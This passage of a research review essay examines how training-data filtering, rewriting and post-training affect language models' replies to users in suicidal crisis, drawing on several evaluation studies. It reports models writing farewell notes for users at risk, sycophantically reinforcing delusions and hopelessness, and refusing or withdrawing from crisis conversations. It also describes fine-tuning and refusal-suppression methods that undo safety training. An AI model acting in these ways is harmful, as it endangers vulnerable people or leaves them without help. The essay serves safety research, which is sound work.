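In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) respond to the argument for exposure. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and for others they hid only the medical words and phrases. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained with medical words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing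 many more ordinary questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford explain why their result can differ from the findings on toxicity. A model with no medical training can refuse whenever it meets unfamiliar words, but toxic posts consist largely of familiar words, so the model has to understand how a writer is using them. The same is true of accounts of distress. A filter for dangerous words would hide nothing in "I told my sister I was tired again." The filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A chatbot that similarly couldn't tell a student's question about self-harm from a cry for help would be of little use to either person.

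Removing text has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33 per cent and preserved its useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O’Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such filtering also makes openly released models harder to tamper with, because tampering can't easily bring out knowledge a model never learned.

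This supports deleting descriptions of suicide methods. It gives less support for deleting people's accounts of their own distress, or for deleting drug reports containing facts that can also protect readers.

### Later tests of rewriting

There appears to be no published test of rewriting on a model much larger than the one in the original study. The team's follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again used models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, as in the original study. The models given the rewritten pages and refusals from 20 or 60 per cent onwards were the safest under ordinary use.

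Models that started on the rewritten text earlier also saw more of it, so amount and timing varied together. But the safest models weren't the ones that saw the most, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. All the models that received rewritten text kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the results fit Tice and colleagues' finding that examples near the end have the most influence. A developer might therefore be able to rewrite only part of the training data.

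An independent study by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Safe Data*, was less favourable. They invented a small medical world in which compounds lead to good or bad outcomes. A model may say what a compound does, but it must not name one to someone who wants to cause harm. They trained very small models on different versions of the text and tested whether the models still refused after fine-tuning on harmless material.

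The model trained on rewritten text gave the forbidden answer in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a model trained on text with the forbidden statements removed. The second model could still often work out the answer by reversing what it knew about a compound's effects. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought the rate close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 per cent.

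Rewriting did badly here, as one would expect, because the rewritten sentences kept the dangerous fact and added an explanation that it was dangerous. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on rewriting for text that contains instructions or methods. It doesn't show whether rewriting would change a model's attitude to self-harm, because the invented world contains facts but no opinions.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested the model released with *Safety Pretraining*. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75 per cent of harmful requests, as did a model with ordinary pretraining. Their alternative leaves the text unchanged and inserts a short judgement, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words, so that the model learns to check its own writing. After the same fine-tuning, their model complied with 7 per cent of harmful requests, and the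 method also helped a model with 4 billion parameters. When the developer did not control how others fine-tuned and ran the model, the rate rose to almost 80 per cent.

Commercial developers may use simpler methods than these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data and leaving the rest of the safety work to post-training. It doesn't mention rewriting, and it lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

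## Chatbots in conversations about suicide

A company that keeps accounts of suicidal crises in its pretraining data relies on post-training to stop the Assistant from adopting the outlook expressed in them. Tests of released chatbots can show how well post-training works by checking whether the Assistant ever tells someone in crisis that suicide is a reasonable choice, though they rarely show where a reply came from. The companies have a strong reason to find out. OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over people who died by suicide after discussing it with a chatbot, according to Axios' *Study*.

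### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

The broadest independent test comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them to be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised patterns from real chats, which Transluce used to make the simulations more realistic.

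Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are harder to classify as good or bad.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than earlier models to encourage users to turn to other people. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These percentages show large differences between generations and among the newest models, but they don't measure endorsement of suicide.

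"Almost never" is uncertain because fifty thousand conversations come to only about 650 for each variant, and only some of those were about suicide. When a test of n conversations finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence), so a model that endorsed suicide in none of 200 conversations could do so in up to 1.5 per cent of similar ones. The rate should be lower with real users, who are mostly less difficult than Transluce's, but a popular chatbot talks to so many people that even a low rate could affect many of them.

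Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies no longer offer them in their consumer apps. Those apps may have had safeguards that the developer interface lacked. For the models Transluce could test both ways, the app was generally no safer than the developer interface, apart from banners pointing to sources of help.

OpenAI's own estimates also show progress, with ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations falling short of the company's desired behaviour 65 to 80 per cent less often than before. But OpenAI decides what counts as desired behaviour, and a reply can fall short of it without endorsing harm.

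Greater empathy probably doesn't explain why newer models are safer. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) scored 2,100 replies by GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. They found no significant difference in empathy between the three models, although thousands of users had complained that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy.

The newer models were presumably trained on much the same forums as the older ones. If so, training on accounts of suicidal crises isn't enough to make a released Assistant endorse suicide often. The accounts may still have contributed to the failures of earlier models. Comparing generations can't show whether they did, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its pretraining data as well as its post-training.

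### Farewell notes and stories

Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats a user's crisis as a practical task. Transluce found that recent models would help with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested that the story was about the user. In the few conversations where these models still helped someone prepare for death, they often did so by writing farewell notes to loved ones.

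Suppose a user describes losing a job and falling out with a brother, then asks for a story in which a man who has lost his job says goodbye to his brother. The request is ordinary on its own, since novelists ask for such scenes. A model can detect the danger only by connecting the story with what the user said earlier. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that". She also described a friend who had been writing suicide fiction with Claude, which had predicted how Schwettmann might react.

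A farewell note only partly fits the definition of endorsement. The model writes in the user's voice and needn't recommend anything, just as a model asked for a drug report writes as somebody who took the drug. But if the Assistant discusses the note's wording as it would discuss a resignation letter, it treats the user's death as a normal thing to plan for, which would be endorsement even if it never praises suicide. Helping with the note could also do harm whether or not the response endorses suicide.

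Axios reports that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then write a suicide note for them. This is an improvement on older models, which more often wrote the note without expressing concern. But the user can still ignore the advice and keep the note, just as a user could ignore the "DO NOT USE" label on the code that a fine-tuned model wrote in the experiment on warnings.

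When a user asks for fiction about suicide, a model could stop and ask whether the story is about them, as a sympathetic writing teacher would. Refusing all such requests would be a poor solution, because stories of people who got through a crisis can reduce suicidal thoughts.

### GPT-4's texts about suicide

An earlier model refused to write such texts much more often. *Evaluating the Quality of Suicide-Related Narratives Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a conference abstract, describes a pilot study in which researchers sent GPT-4 100 requests for texts about suicide. The study covered five styles: broadsheet news, tabloid news, adult fiction, teenage fiction and posts by social media influencers. The researchers excluded 78 responses, mainly because GPT-4 had refused, and scored 32. That makes 110 responses to 100 requests, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or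 count something other than requests.

| Feature | Texts out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A message of hope | 32 | 100% |
| Alternatives to suicidal behaviour | 23 | 72% |
| Story mainly about society's efforts to prevent suicide | 13 | 41% |
| Mention of an epidemic or escalating crisis of suicide | 11 | 34% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 largely follows guidelines for responsible reporting, and does so more often than human writers. The hopeful messages seem typical of it. All 32 texts had one, which implies a true share of at least 89 per cent among similar texts, even allowing for chance. But the sample includes only texts that GPT-4 agreed to write, and most were news reports or influencer posts, so the result shows little about its fiction.

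Mentions of an epidemic or growing crisis were the most common harmful feature. With so few texts, the true share could be between about 20 and 52 per cent. WHO advises journalists against the word "epidemic", which the Austrian newspaper study linked to rising suicide rates. GPT-4 could easily have learned this language from newspapers. A filter that removed posts promoting suicide from the training data would leave those articles in.

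The researchers planned to collect 825 texts from GPT-4, xAI's Grok and the Chinese model ERNIE. They expected Grok and ERNIE to give substantially different results from GPT-4, partly because xAI had promoted Grok as less politically correct. This comparison would test developers' choices, but it wouldn't measure how any of the models responds when a user in crisis asks for advice.

### A model that withdraws

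In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 American therapists and trainees judge replies from OLMo-2-32B, a language model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Each participant played several fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors, one per message, including hopelessness, past self-harm and past suicidal thoughts. Participants put the messages in their own words and labelled every reply before continuing, which produced 829 labelled replies.

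The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek some kind of support. It named a specific service, such as a crisis line, in only 41 per cent of replies, and invited the user to keep talking about the problem in 14 per cent.

These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For messages about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 per cent at the start of a conversation to 0.8 per cent by the seventh message (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5 per cent). Judd and colleagues worry that users who have confided in a chatbot because they fear stigma may feel rejected. They cite research in clinical settings which found that asking people about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

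The withdrawal wasn't caused by a failure to notice the risk. The odds that the model acknowledged the danger rose by 62 per cent for roughly every two messages. For a user who mentioned past suicidal thoughts, the chance of acknowledgment in the first reply was 27 per cent, which is odds of 0.27/0.73 ≈ 0.37. Three increases of 62 per cent give

0.37 × 1.62³ ≈ 1.57,

or a chance of about 61 per cent by the seventh message. The model was becoming more likely to name the danger while becoming less likely to invite the user to talk about it.

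The script may have exaggerated the withdrawal. The fictional clients moved on to the next risk factor whatever the model's reply, so they never accepted an invitation, and a model might reasonably stop offering one. A conversation in which the client sometimes accepts would test this. None of the five labels covered encouragement of suicide, so the study didn't measure how often OLMo endorses it.

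OLMo doesn't seem to be the only model that fails to direct people to specific help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to sources of help.

### Tracing a phrase to its source

OLMo is unusual because its developer has released its training data and code. If it gave a harmful reply, outside researchers could look for the training texts that led to it. With ChatGPT or Claude, only the model's developer could do this.

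Suppose OLMo told someone that the calm a drug brought was "worth a few bad days". A researcher could search the pretraining and post-training data for those words and close variants. Matches might come from a drug forum, a novel, or a doctor quoting a patient. They might also come from the example answers that taught the Assistant how to reply, which would point to a very different cause.

Finding the phrase would show that the model could have learned it there, not that it did. Short phrases appear in many places, and a model can put familiar words together for the first time. To test the connection, the researcher could train a second copy without the matching documents and calculate

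effect = log p(phrase | conversation, all documents) − log p(phrase | conversation, matches removed).

As an invented example, if removing the matches cut the phrase's probability from 0.004 to 0.001, the effect would be log 4, or about 1.39. A third copy of the model, trained without an equal number of randomly chosen forum posts, would show whether those particular documents mattered. If that copy gave the phrase a probability of 0.0038, the effect of removing random posts would be only about 0.05.

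Training a model of OLMo's size three times would be expensive. A cheaper version could change only the last part of a small model's pretraining, as the experiment with altered losses did with OLMo 1B. But a small model might not give the reply, and the last part of pretraining has more influence than the rest.

This method is better at tracing words than attitudes. In the story experiments, models learned to like spreadsheets from body language alone, so searching for a stated preference would not have found the source. A model could likewise learn from thousands of forum posts that a drug is worth taking and express the idea in words that appear in none of them, so a search with no matches wouldn't rule out the forum as the source.

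Judd and colleagues leave it to later research to explain why OLMo withdraws. None of the evaluations described here traces an endorsement of suicide to particular accounts in the training data.

### Telling the model how to reply

A model may be able to help someone in crisis and still not do so by default. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving eight models a written protocol developed with clinicians. The models replied to 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and about 1,740 social media posts from two other collections.

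The protocol distinguishes three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should say that it is worried about the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, and direct them to emergency services, the American crisis line 988 and someone they trust. It should end by asking whether they are safe. The reply should contain no general advice and stay under about 150 words.

In another version of the test, the researchers told the models what a post contained but not how to respond. For the Reddit posts, they gave the models a list of themes that a program had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. GPT-5-nano then checked every reply for 29 faults, including ignoring what the person had said, giving wrong information and agreeing uncritically. The table shows what percentage of replies to Reddit posts had at least one fault.

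| Model | No help | Themes only | Protocol only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 |

Without the protocol, the most common fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed. The protocol reduced the overall fault rate significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons across the three collections. One exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash on posts from X, where the rate was 16.9 per cent without the protocol and 16.5 per cent with it.

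Some of the improvement may come from how little the protocol lets a model say. A short reply with no general advice has fewer chances to be wrong, and the instructions already supply most of its contents. The fall in faults shows that even small models could give much more careful replies without further training. It doesn't show that the replies helped, because the researchers didn't ask people in crisis which replies they preferred.

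Naming the themes for Llama cut the share of Reddit posts it refused or avoided engaging with from 12.9 per cent to 1.2 per cent, but raised its fault rate by 16 points. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal in Llama and Phi-4-mini, the models also engaged more, and in most comparisons a larger share of their replies had faults. Reducing refusals therefore solves only part of the problem, because a model must also respond well when it engages.

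The protocol could work by making the Assistant answer more like a clinician, which means giving that voice more weight in the two-voice formula. It could also work by supplying rules that any voice would follow. The researchers could test these explanations by removing the instructions about content and keeping only a description of a calm, experienced crisis worker. If the number of faults stayed low, the change of voice would probably be enough on its own.

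### Why a model might give a harmful reply

A model that gives a harmful reply might be repeating patterns from forum posts in its training data, but other causes are possible. It might agree with whatever the user seems to believe, stay in a role the user gave it, change its manner over a long conversation, or miss signs of danger. Several of these can happen together.

The best explanation for why older models reinforced delusions seems to be that they tended to agree with users. A delusion is usually about the person's own life, so the training data is unlikely to have included an account of it. The models could have learned to agree with people from online communities, or from post-training that rewarded pleasing answers. The same tendency could also lead a model to endorse suicide when a hopeless user asks it to confirm that nothing will improve.

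Training on forum text could produce the same reply, because people on forums often express hopelessness and get answers from others who feel the same. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the user's style independently of what the user wants to hear. The table shows invented percentages of harmful replies under each explanation.

| User's message | If the model agrees with users | If forum style evokes a forum voice |
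|---|---|---|
| Plain style, wants to be challenged | 1 | 1 |
| Forum style, wants to be challenged | 1 | 6 |
| Plain style, wants agreement | 6 | 1 |
| Forum style, wants agreement | 6 | 6 |

A real model would probably show some of both effects. Tests that use only the last kind of message can't tell them apart, and many realistic tests use that kind.

Role-play needs a different comparison. The experimenter could ask the model to write a despairing character's monologue and then ask it, outside the story, what it thinks the user should do. If that answer is as careful as it would have been without the story, the model has kept the character's opinion separate from its own. If the character's opinion carries over into the answer, the story has changed what the Assistant endorses.

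Clinicians worry about long conversations because the quality of a chatbot's advice tends to decline as they go on. A co-founder of Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots and earns money from advising the leading labs, makes this point in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, which is short compared with months of confiding in a chatbot. To separate the effect of length from that of subject, an experimenter could send the same final message after a long conversation about gardening, after an equally long one about the user's despair, and on its own. If only the conversation about despair made the reply worse, a likely cause would be the drift away from the Assistant's manner that Lu and colleagues observed.

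A transcript from a lawsuit can show that a chatbot gave a harmful reply, but not how often it would do so or why. When researchers at Stanford replayed harmful conversations about delusions to many models, newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, behaved much better in the replay than it had originally. One reason is that the researchers had selected conversations that went badly, and a model that gives a bad reply once will often give a better one on a second attempt. The original chats may also have included memories of earlier conversations, which the replay left out.

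The evidence on missed signals is mixed. Mpathic found that models did fairly well when the risk was explicit but struggled when it was subtle, particularly with eating disorders. If missed signals were the main problem in the study by Goel and colleagues, telling the models what a post contained should have improved their replies. Across 24 comparisons, this information significantly reduced faults in five, increased them in seven and made no clear difference in twelve. But many of the posts came from a forum about suicide, where the danger was often already plain. To test whether a model that writes a farewell note has missed the signs, an experimenter could add an open statement of suicidal intent just before the request. If the model then turned to the user instead of writing the note, it had probably missed the earlier signs, but if it still wrote the note, it was putting the task first.

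Differences between companies suggest that post-training matters a lot. Nicholls, a researcher whose work IBTimes UK reports, found that some labs' models largely stayed safe in extended conversations while others validated extremely harmful outcomes. He argues that the danger comes from engineering choices, not from a flaw in the technology. This is evidence against the idea that training on web text makes harmful replies unavoidable. Forum text could still be the source of those replies, since the safer labs may have filtered it out or trained their models more thoroughly to resist it.

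There is very little direct evidence that chatbots adopt a forum voice. Goel and colleagues traced the internal activity behind 20 inattentive replies from three small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, activity related to suicide led to activity related to depression, and then to the formatting of a forum post and an apology. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. In their main tests, the prompt introduced each message as a "post" and left a space for the "response", so a forum-like reply may have been a reasonable way to answer.

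A stronger test would send plain and forum-style messages to two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on posts from suicide forums. If only that copy gave more harmful replies to the forum-style messages than to the plain ones, the posts would be the cause. If both did, the model could have learned to connect the style with the attitude elsewhere, for example from novels or from newspapers that quote such posts.
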